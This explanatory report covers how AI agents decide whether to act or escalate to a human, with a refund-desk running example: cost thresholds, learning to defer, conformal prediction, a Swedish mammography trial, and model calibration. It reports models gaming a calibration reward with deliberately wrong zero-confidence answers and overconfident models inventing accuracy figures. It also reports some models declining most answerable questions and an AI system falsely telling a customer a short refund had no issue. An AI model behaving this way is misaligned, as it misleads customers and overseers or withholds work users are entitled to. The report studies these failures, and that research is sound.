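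In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply the rule to AI agents. By their Theorem 1, if the agent's estimates are perfectly calibrated, 1 − *c*/*w* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. With a lower threshold, the agent handles some cases that cost more than $6 on average, and with a higher one, the shop spends $6 on some reviews to prevent a smaller expected loss. However, the threshold is unique only if some cases fall close to it. If the shop never received a refund request rated between 0.88 and 0.92, every threshold in that range would cost the same.

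The rule also works backwards, as a quick check on a threshold somebody picked by feel. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense only if a mistake costs five times as much as a review. The repair agent that Liang and colleagues demonstrated used 0.8 for changes to a simulated online checkout. On a real checkout, a wrong change could easily cost far more than five messages to an engineer.

Companies usually know *c* fairly well, but *w* may include lost customers and is often a guess. If the shop thinks a wrong refund decision costs somewhere between $40 and $100, the threshold lies between 0.85 and 0.94.

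The cost of a mistake may also depend on which mistake the AI system makes. Suppose paying a refund that the shop doesn't owe costs $60, but refusing one that it does owe costs $150, because the customer leaves. The system should then pay without review only if the probability that the shop owes the money is above 0.90, refuse without review only if it is below 0.04, and send everything in between to an employee. A single confidence threshold of 0.90 for both decisions would let the system refuse too many customers without review.

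### Allowing for human error

Employees also make mistakes. If they get a share *e* of escalated cases wrong, and those mistakes cost the same *w*, then escalating costs *c* + *ew*. The AI system should escalate when this is less than (1 − *p*)*w*, or

*p* < 1 − *c*/*w* − *e*

With an employee error rate of 0.04, the shop's threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.86. For example, a refund rated 0.88 costs $7.20 on average if the system acts and $8.40 if an employee decides ($6 for the review and $2.40 for possible mistakes).

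The shop needs to measure *e* on escalated cases, which are probably harder than average. A clerk who gets 2% of ordinary refunds wrong might get 10% of the escalated ones wrong, and the threshold would then be 0.80.

In the extreme case, the clerk approves whatever the AI system proposes. The clerk's error rate is then 1 − *p*, so each review costs $6 and changes nothing. On cost alone, the shop should never escalate to this clerk, but finding out why the clerk isn't checking would be better.

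### When the AI system's estimates are wrong

Theorem 2 in *Act or Escalate?* covers an AI system whose estimates of its probability of being right are all off by the same amount, *μ*. If the true probability is *p*, the system reports *p* + *μ*. With a threshold of *τ*, it escalates only when *p* is below *τ* − *μ*. For example, a system that overstates its probability of being right by 0.05 and uses a threshold of 0.90 escalates only when the true probability is below 0.85.

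Under the theorem, expected cost also rises with the size of the bias, in either direction. Suppose 200 of the shop's 1,000 refunds have true probabilities spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.90. They should go to an employee at $6 each, but the overconfident system handles them at an average cost of $7.50, so the shop loses $300. If the bias were 0.10 and another 200 refunds were spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.85, the loss would be $1,200. Doubling the bias quadruples the loss because more refunds go the wrong way and each one costs more. A large bias can therefore cancel out the savings from escalation, even though a small one costs little.

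The bias in these estimates varies with the model and the type of task, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found in their experiments. If the shop knew that every estimate was 0.05 too high, it could raise the threshold to 0.95. But a system might be overconfident about damaged goods and underconfident about late parcels, and no single correction would fix both.

### Learning to defer

The cost rule uses one average rate for human error, but employees are better at some cases than at others. In a method called learning to defer, developers train the routing rule on past decisions by both the AI system and the employees, so that it learns which cases the employees handle better than the AI system.

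Mozannar and Sontag write the quantity to minimise, called the loss, as

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ **1**(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) · **1**(*r*(*x*) = 0) + **1**(*m* ≠ *y*) · **1**(*r*(*x*) = 1) ]

Here *x* is the information about the case, *y* the right answer, *h*(*x*) the AI system's answer and *m* the employee's answer. The routing rule *r*(*x*) is 1 if the case goes to the employee and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol **1**( ) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E means the average over all cases. The loss is the share of cases in which whoever decides gets it wrong.

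The best rule under this loss is to escalate only if the employee is at least as likely as the AI system to be right. Mozannar and Sontag's framework can also include a charge for asking the employee. With the shop's costs, escalation then pays only if the employee's chance of being right is more than *c*/*w*, or 10 percentage points, higher than the system's. The probabilities below are invented:

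| Case | AI right | Employee right | Average cost if AI acts | Average cost if employee decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part refund on an order with three overlapping discounts | 70% | 65% | $18.00 | $27.00 |
| Missing parcel, where the employee can phone the courier | 88% | 99% | $7.20 | $6.60 |
| Ordinary return | 97% | 98% | $1.80 | $7.20 |

A fixed threshold of 0.86 would escalate the discount calculation because the AI system is unsure, even though the employee is worse at it. It would also leave the missing parcel to the system, although a phone call would be slightly cheaper. Mozannar and Sontag stress that the expert may have information the software lacks, as in the courier example.

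The loss is hard to minimise directly because each case counts as either 0 or 1. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more answer and train the model on a smooth substitute for the loss. This substitute rewards the model for choosing the right answer, and for choosing "defer" on cases the expert got right. They prove that minimising it leads to the best rule, at least with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

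A simpler approach is to train the AI system by itself, estimate how often the expert is right and send each case to whichever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. If the model is trained together with the routing rule, it can learn the smaller group well while the rule sends the larger group to the expert.

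The main practical obstacle is that the shop would need past cases with the right answer and an employee's decision for each. If employees see only the cases that the AI system escalates, the shop can't tell how well they would decide the others, so it would have to give them a random sample of those as well.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train the routing rule with fewer expert queries. The method consults at most one expert per example and chooses examples where the remaining candidate rules disagree most. In experiments, it matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the usual queries.

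With several experts, the rule also has to choose among them. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) found that extending the 2020 method to several experts could put an expert's "probability" of being right above 1, and that an error in one expert's estimate could spread to the others. It proposed estimating each expert's probability separately. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues also choose what information the expert receives, with separate fees for the expert and the information. On a refund desk, a junior clerk with the courier's delivery photo might be as accurate as a senior clerk without it, and cheaper.

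These results don't show that learning to defer would beat a simple threshold on a refund desk. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on image classification, offensive language and chest X-rays, partly with simulated experts. Real employees learn, get tired and leave, so a rule based on last year's team may no longer fit.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the error rate without assuming that the AI system's probabilities are accurate. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the approach in a 2005 book. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

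To use it, the shop could take 999 past refund requests that have known right answers and weren't used to train the AI system. For each request, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right answer, so a higher score means the system did worse. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th, because 90% of (999 + 1) is 900. Suppose that score is 0.70. For each new request, the system keeps every answer with a score of 0.70 or less, which means every answer to which it gives a probability of at least 30%.

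If the system gives 93% to "pay" and 7% to "refuse", only "pay" remains, but if it gives 60% and 40%, both remain. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) turn this into an escalation rule. The system acts if exactly one answer remains and escalates if several or none do.

The guarantee is that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. The shop can therefore expect that, on average, no more than 100 of every 1,000 requests will end in a wrong automated decision. But more than 10% of the automated decisions could be wrong. If both answers remain for 400 of 1,000 requests, those 400 sets always contain the right answer, so all 100 permitted misses could fall among the other 600. Up to one in six automated decisions could then be wrong.

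A system can also do well on average while getting nearly every case in one group wrong. If 30 of 1,000 refund requests are fraudulent, it could miss every one and still be right 97% of the time. The shop can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for each possible answer, using only past cases where that answer was right. It would then have one cut-off for "fraud" and another for "honest", and the 90% guarantee would apply to fraudulent and honest requests separately.

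Singh and colleagues measured how much this matters on 15 public datasets in which one outcome is less common than the other, including loan defaults, card fraud, hospital readmissions and machine failures. They tested every combination of seven types of model and three ways of adjusting the probabilities, with ten random seeds each, for a total of 3,150 runs. The target was for the sets to contain the right answer in 90% of cases. For the rare cases, they contained it only 30.5% of the time with one overall cut-off, but 92.2% of the time with separate cut-offs. On data about air-pressure systems in Scania trucks, where 1.7% of the records are failures, separate cut-offs raised the figure for failures from 0.8% to 89.8% with one family of models.

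Separate cut-offs protect better but require more human work, raising the share of escalated cases from 12.5% to 38.3%. Whether the extra protection justifies the extra work depends on the cost of review, and the benchmark is less convincing here because it reports two different costs for the same threshold. Singh and colleagues set the cost of a false alarm at 1 and of a missed rare case at 10. With reviews at 0.5, they report an average cost of 0.313 per case for their preferred method, 38.6% less than the 0.510 for a threshold based on costs alone. But their summary of results lists 0.340 for that threshold, which would reduce the saving to about 8%.

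The summary also lists an average cost of 0.021 for a method that escalates 71.9% of cases. That is possible only if reviews are almost free, since reviews alone would cost about 0.36 per case if each cost 0.5. The finding about rare cases is much stronger and doesn't depend on these cost figures. Singh and colleagues also estimate that escalation still saves money if reviewers make mistakes in fewer than 18% of cases, but this figure depends on the costs chosen for the estimate.

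Conformal prediction can fail when cases change, because its guarantee assumes that new cases resemble past ones, as if someone had shuffled them all together. If the shop starts selling furniture, requests about scratched tables will have little in common with past requests about shoes, and the 90% guarantee may no longer hold. Singh and colleagues recommend recording outcomes and updating the cut-offs as new confirmed answers arrive. A new version of the AI model also changes the scores, so the shop would need to recalculate the cut-offs before using the new version.

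Rare answers cause a further problem because a cut-off based on few examples is unreliable. Singh and colleagues advise special methods for groups with fewer than 50 past cases. With fewer than nine, no usable cut-off can give a 90% guarantee, so the system has to include that answer in every set.

### A threshold in practice: breast cancer screening in Sweden

The best evidence on a threshold in real use comes from medicine. In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide which scans need two readers and which need one. The full trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography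 Screening*).

The software scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for the riskier scans the software also marked suspicious areas. A radiologist read every scan, so the trial does not show that AI can clear scans alone. The arrangement is similar to a refund desk where one clerk checks every refund and a second clerk also checks the risky ones.

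| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

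Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last three rows come from the final results, published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues). Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, are the most important check on the threshold because they include tumours that the readers missed. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The actual rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore met the standard, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

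Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, explain that the software's developers calibrated the scores to put about a tenth of scans in each group. In earlier studies, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. A threshold of 10 therefore picks out the riskiest scans, but it doesn't correspond to a particular probability of cancer, and the researchers did not derive it from costs. In the trial, only 7.2% of scans scored 10, which shows that a cut-off set on other data can select a different share of local cases.

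For an extra-high-risk group, the researchers instead used scores from the screening population to set a cut-off of 9.8, which was meant to select the top 1% and selected 1.2%. They told radiologists to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the radiologists called back only 38.9%. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision, since they kept false alarms low by rejecting many of the software's warnings.

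The trial also had safeguards. When the software failed to score a scan, as happened for 342 women, the scan went through standard double reading. Scans with a single reader went only to radiologists with more than two years' experience. The researchers also decided in advance that, at a safety check after 80,000 women, the detection rate in the AI group had to be above three cancers per 1,000 women. The actual rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

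The threshold clearly reduced the number of readings, but the extra cancers may have been found more because of the marks on the scans, or because radiologists looked harder when they saw a high score. The trial used one AI product and one make of scanner in one region of Sweden. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also points out that it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. Larger studies are under way. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports on a £10 million programme intended to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

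### Tuning a threshold in use

A company can start with the cost rule and then check it against its own cases. The shop could take 1,000 past refunds, have an employee establish the right decision for each, and calculate what would have happened at different thresholds. With invented but plausible figures, *c* at $6 and *w* at $60, the results might look like this:

| Escalate below | Refunds escalated | Wrong automated decisions | Total cost if reviewers are always right | Total cost if reviewers get 4% wrong |
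|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 73 | $4,740 | $4,884 |
| 0.80 | 140 | 53 | $4,020 | $4,356 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 29 | $3,540 | $4,260 |
| 0.95 | 550 | 9 | $3,840 | $5,160 |
| Always | 1,000 | 0 | $6,000 | $8,400 |

The shop can plot the number of wrong automated decisions against the share of refunds it escalates. With a useful confidence score, this curve falls steeply at first. Here, escalating the least certain 30% of refunds removes 71 of the 100 errors. If it removed only about 30, escalating by score would be no better than escalating at random, and no threshold could make the score useful. The shop should choose the threshold on one set of refunds and test it on another, because the best threshold on one set may partly reflect chance.

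The curve will go out of date, so the shop needs to keep randomly auditing refunds that went through without review. The employee who checks them should decide each case before seeing the AI system's answer, to avoid automation bias. Even if an audit of 300 refunds finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1%.

The average error rate can't show whether the threshold is in the right place, because the cost rule applies to refunds right at the threshold, where up to 10% can be wrong before review pays for itself. In the table, only 4.1% of the automated decisions at a threshold of 0.90 are wrong, but that alone doesn't justify lowering the threshold. The shop should also audit an extra sample of refunds just above it. Among 200 refunds rated between 0.90 and 0.92, it should find about 18 errors. If it finds 30, the system is probably overconfident in this range, and the threshold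 should go up.

The shop can also set a different threshold for each type of case, since the cost of a mistake varies so much. The examples below assume that the company loses the full amount when the system makes a mistake:

| Type of case | Cost of review | Cost of a mistake | Threshold with perfect reviewers | Threshold if reviewers get 4% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 refund | $6 | $5 | Never escalate | Never escalate |
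| $24 refund | $6 | $24 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| $240 refund | $6 | $240 | 0.975 | 0.935 |
| $400 technician visit | $2 | $400 | 0.995 | 0.955 |

A fixed $200 spending limit is a cruder version of the same idea. The $240 refund that the AI system rated 93% likely to be right would pass the general threshold of 0.90 but go to an employee under either threshold for its type. For the $5 row, the formula ignores the risk that customers will discover that the shop never reviews small refunds and some will ask for many of them.

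These thresholds also depend on an employee being available. When the queue is long, each escalation delays other customers too, which raises *c* and lowers the threshold.

Splitting cases into types leaves fewer of each to learn from. A shop with thousands of $24 refunds a month can easily check whether a threshold of 0.75 is right for them. If it gets only 30 injury complaints a year, it can't estimate an error rate well enough to set a threshold. A fixed rule that sends all 30 to an employee would take a few hours of staff time.

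## How reliable an AI's estimate of its own confidence is

The software needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right about a particular refund before it can apply a threshold of 0.90. Products get this number in several ways, and some of the scores don't measure that likelihood.

### Where the number comes from

Many customer-service products use an intent classifier, a program that matches a customer's message to one of the company's preset topics, such as "refund status" or "change of address". The typical cutoff of about 60% that Wulf and colleagues report for ServiceNow applies only to confidence in this match, so a high score for "refund status" doesn't mean the company owes the customer a refund.

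A low score doesn't always bring in an employee either. According to ServiceNow's *Natural Language Understanding topic discovery logic in Virtual Agent* (2025), the software picks a topic if only one reaches the cutoff or if the runner-up is far behind. If several topics score close together, it shows the customer a list. If none reaches the cutoff, it can use a keyword search instead. In an example from Wulf and colleagues, a technician reports a loud grinding noise. The report probably matches no topic well, so it goes to an expert. If the technician types a familiar error code instead, the score may be high even though the stored repair instructions are out of date.

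Confidence cutoffs from different products aren't comparable. Cognigy, another vendor, sets its default at 0.4 and has a second cutoff at 0.2 for asking customers to confirm what they meant. A company can find a better cutoff than the default by testing the classifier on its own messages. ServiceNow's *NLU model settings* describes a tool that recommends a cutoff, but only if the company supplies at least 100 test messages.

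Language models offer other sources of a score, and each can be high when the refund is wrong:

| Source | What a high score means | How the refund can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intent classifier | The message closely matches a known topic | The customer wants a refund that the shop doesn't owe |
| Token probabilities | The model gave its own wording a high probability | A stock phrase such as "You will receive a full refund" can score well whatever the policy says |
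| Stated percentage | The model wrote a high number when asked how sure it was | The model generates the number as text, and it may not match the model's record |
| Repeated answers | The model gave the same answer most times | The model misreads the returns policy the same way each time |
| Separate checking model | A second model accepted the answer | Both models rely on the same outdated policy |

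A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece, called a token, has a probability. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the probabilities of an answer's tokens into one score by taking their geometric mean. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is the cube root of their product, or 0.88. Token probabilities weren't available for two of the three models they tested, so a company that rents a model may have to use one of the other methods.

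### What models do when they can escalate

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju instead inferred a model's confidence from what it did. They gave eight models cases with a known outcome: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people rated a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. In its first reply, the model predicted the outcome. It then saw that prediction again and had to either act on it or escalate to a person.

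In most runs, the prompt also included a hint from a simple statistical model and the hint's accuracy. For example, the hint might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this accuracy to find the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold. The last column below shows what each threshold would imply about costs under the cost rule.

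| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake, in reviews, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% comes from fitting a straight line to the results, and means the line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the hint is always right. None of the other thresholds is wrong in itself, because these prompts didn't mention costs. But a shop that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions could see far fewer escalations. Model size didn't predict how readily a model would escalate, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one and the larger GPT-5 model less readily.

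The researchers estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the hint and measuring how often the model escalated. If a model escalated 30% of cases without a hint, and also 30% when the hint was 85% accurate, they put its self-estimate at 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was 75–80%. The 66% figure is rough because some of the curves were noisy and the method assumes that a model responds to its own uncertainty the same way it responds to a stated accuracy, which may not be true.

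An average can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its accuracy of 78%, but it was underconfident by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overconfident by up to 27 on toxic comments. An organization should therefore check calibration for each type of case.

### Telling the model what mistakes cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation. The best choice was therefore to escalate when the hint's accuracy was below 75% and act when it was above, and they counted a model's choice as correct if it followed this rule.

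| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen's decisions improved only when it was both given the costs and allowed to reason. With reasoning alone, its predictions got better but it escalated too little. With both, it still made the wrong choice about one time in five, although the prompt contained every number it needed, so the paper's description of these results as near-optimal is somewhat too favorable.

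Fine-tuning (further training on examples) removed nearly all of these errors. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. With an accuracy of 80% and a cost ratio of four, for example, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should act. The tuned model scored 100% on the standard prompts, even for film preferences, which weren't in its training data.

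Without the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% also overstates how well the model did, because it averages six cost ratios, from 2 to 50. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any invented figure in that range leads to escalation, which is usually right. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75% and the exact figure matters much more. The model made the right choice only 48–68% of the time at that ratio, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

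The training taught the model to apply the cost rule, which ordinary software can do in one line of code, but not to judge how often its own answers are right. A refund desk's cases don't come with a hint of known accuracy, so the desk would still need to get an accuracy figure, for example from its own records of similar refunds.

### Rewarding a model for declining to answer

One reason for overconfidence is that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help. I-CALM changes these incentives in the prompt, without any training. It asks for a stated confidence, lists some principles about honesty, and announces a payoff of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If the probability of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, so it beats declining only when

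2*p* − 1 > 0.4, or *p* > 0.70

Raising the payoff for declining raises this threshold. The payoffs are only words, and the model never receives them.

Zong and colleagues tested the prompt on questions about obscure facts. Whenever a model declined, they made it guess anyway, so they could see whether it had held back a wrong answer or a right one. These are the results for GPT-5 mini:

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Wrong answers held back | Right answers kept |
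|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| Told to write "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |

When one model was told it could answer "I don't know", it withheld more than half of the answers it would have gotten right. Given the same instruction, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. At that rate, an AI handling refunds would send nearly every case to an employee.

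Averaged over three models, I-CALM separated right answers from wrong ones 28.7% better than the strongest alternative that answered equally many questions. With GPT-5 mini, however, a plain cutoff on stated confidence did slightly better. I-CALM was better calibrated there, and its stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 10 percentage points instead of 17. Calibration matters if the shop compares stated confidence with a threshold based on costs. But more than a third of the answers GPT-5 mini gave were still wrong. A refund system that can look up the order should do better than a model answering obscure questions from memory.

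*Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark, measures both how often models decline questions they should decline and how often they decline questions they should answer. Qwen3-8B got a perfect score on the first measure but declined 36% of the questions it should have answered. The newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 92% on the first measure and declined under 6% of the questions it should have answered.

### Training a model to report its confidence

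Developers can also reward accurate confidence estimates during reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small models to give an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. When they rewarded only right answers, the models became overconfident, because the reward did not penalize reporting 99% confidence in a wrong answer.

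Penalising the gap between confidence and result does not fix the problem on its own. The penalty is (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and *c*² for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence, so a model can avoid it entirely by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting a confidence of zero. In the experiments, accuracy fell to almost nothing.

Adding one point for a right answer solves this. If the model reports its true probability *p*, it earns on average

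*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

This average increases with *p*, so the model scores highest by answering as well as it can and reporting its confidence accurately. But if developers double the penalty, the average becomes 2*p*² − *p*, which is below zero whenever *p* is less than one half. On these hard questions, the model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores zero.

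Tan and colleagues found this pattern in practice. On the hard questions in one reading test, a small Qwen model scored 21.0% when trained only for right answers, 20.3% with the single penalty and 9.6% with the double penalty. On a set of difficult maths problems, the double penalty reduced accuracy to nearly zero, and some models learned to answer "Unknown".

Rewards without this loophole mostly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, but with one of them, accuracy on the easier problems in the difficult maths set fell from 53% to 33%. A company that buys a model trained for calibration should therefore check its accuracy too. These experiments used questions with clear right answers, and it would be harder to build such a reward for deciding whether a scratched table deserves a partial refund.

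### How often the newest models guess

The figures from these experiments may not apply to the models a company would choose now, because the experiments used small or older models. *Act or Escalate?* tested versions of Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral. I-CALM used GPT-5 mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B. Tan and colleagues used models with about two to four billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

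More recent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. In its AA-Omniscience test, models answer difficult factual questions without any tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define what they call the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

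This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't get fully right. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean half of the model's answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. A year earlier, GPT-5 had a rate of 81%, although the test has changed since.

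More capable models don't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, and Carbon more than Argon, although the first model in each pair scores higher on the firm's index of general ability. A model that knows more can also give more wrong answers. Out of 1,000 questions, Carbon gets about 580 right and 46 wrong, while the published scores for Opus 5.5 imply about 650 right and 170 wrong. If a wrong answer is much worse than having to ask an employee, Carbon would be the better choice on these figures.

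Unlike in this test, the software at a refund desk can look up the order and the policy. The guess rate is most relevant when that information is missing, such as when the courier's system is down and the AI system must either invent a delivery date or ask someone.

### Confidence over many steps

An AI agent may take ten steps to complete a refund, from finding the order to writing the message. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

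0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Errors are rarely independent, but the chance of success is at least 80% even if the ten 2% risks never overlap and so add up to 20%. If all the errors fall in the same 2% of cases, the chance is 98%. The real figure can also be higher if the agent later corrects a mistake.

A threshold that is sensible for a whole refund is therefore too low for each step. If an agent may take any step it rates at 0.90 or more, a refund with ten steps at exactly 0.90 has only a 35% chance of being fully correct. To reach 90% overall, each step needs to be about 99% reliable. Stricter checks at every step also mean more escalations. If each step has an independent 5% chance of being escalated, about 40% of refunds will reach an employee.

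The confidence score for the last step can be especially misleading. Suppose a customer with two recent orders asks for a refund, and the agent picks one of the orders with 85% confidence. It then reads the delivery record for that order, applies the policy and calculates the amount, each with 99% confidence. If the software checks only the last score, it pays the refund, although there is at least a 15% chance that the agent picked the wrong order. The software should account for the earlier doubt by multiplying the scores, which gives about 82%. This works only if the scores are well calibrated and each one is the probability that its step is right, given that the earlier steps were right.

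Even very capable models are less consistent than you would expect from their scores on single attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, in groups of four related versions. The best five models got 96–98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved images, so a desk that handles mostly text may see fewer failures than one that judges photos of damaged goods. The test used separate questions rather than the linked steps of a single job.

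Some newer benchmarks test parts of the decision to ask for help. The Artificial Analysis Decision Index includes difficult multiple-choice questions that a model can decline to answer, and it tests whether rewording or reordering the options changes the model's decision. If a refund system pays when "pay" is listed first and escalates when it is listed second, even a precise confidence score from it is not useful.

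A shop could test the whole process by planting an early mistake in closed cases, such as a wrong order number at the second step. It would block real payments and record the agent's confidence at each step and whether it corrects the mistake, escalates or finishes the refund. Running the same cases without the mistake would show how often the agent escalates unnecessarily.

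## What happens after a person is called in

When a case reaches an employee, the customer still has the original problem and may also be annoyed that the software didn't help. How much the employee can help depends on what information the AI system passes on, how late the case arrives and how many other customers are waiting.

### What the employee needs to receive

In a sample chat from the Alibaba experiment by Wang and colleagues, a customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The AI system replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over confirmed the order number, checked again, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

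If the AI system had passed on only its conclusion, "refund processed, no issue", the worker could easily have repeated it. A useful handover note has five parts. This one is invented, but it fits the facts of the chat:

| Part of the note | In this case | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The customer paid 653, received 598 and wants to know why | The employee explains that the refund arrived, which the customer knows |
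| Actions already taken | The AI system told the customer there was no issue and paid nothing more | The employee pays twice, or contradicts the earlier answer without apologising |
| Evidence | The order, the payment record and the customer's screenshot | The customer has to send the screenshot again |
| Reason for escalation | The customer disputes the answer | The employee looks for a technical fault |
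| What is unknown | Nobody has explained the missing 55 | The employee treats the question as settled |

A full transcript contains most of this, but Alibaba's workers handle about three chats at once, so they would have to read it while several customers wait. A summary is faster to read, but an AI system that has misunderstood a case will probably summarise it wrongly too. The software should therefore copy amounts, order numbers and completed payments directly from the company's records, and link each claim in the summary to the original message.

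Some systems send a person a single question instead of the whole case. Waymo's robotaxis do this, and an incident in Austin, Texas, shows the risk. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped on 12 January for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so remote agents are not the only ones who make this mistake.

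In the Austin incident, the car was right to stop, and it moved only after an agent wrongly answered "No". In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Waymo states that its cars can reject an agent's advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office's report on seven self-driving vehicle companies, argues that the incident casts doubt on such assurances. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No", but a question like this could at least tell the agent what each answer will do, such as "If you answer 'No', the car will drive past."

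### Whether to show the AI system's conclusion

Showing employees the AI system's answer first may encourage automation bias. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this on images that an AI system had deferred to people. It varied whether participants saw the system's prediction and whether they were told that the system had deferred.

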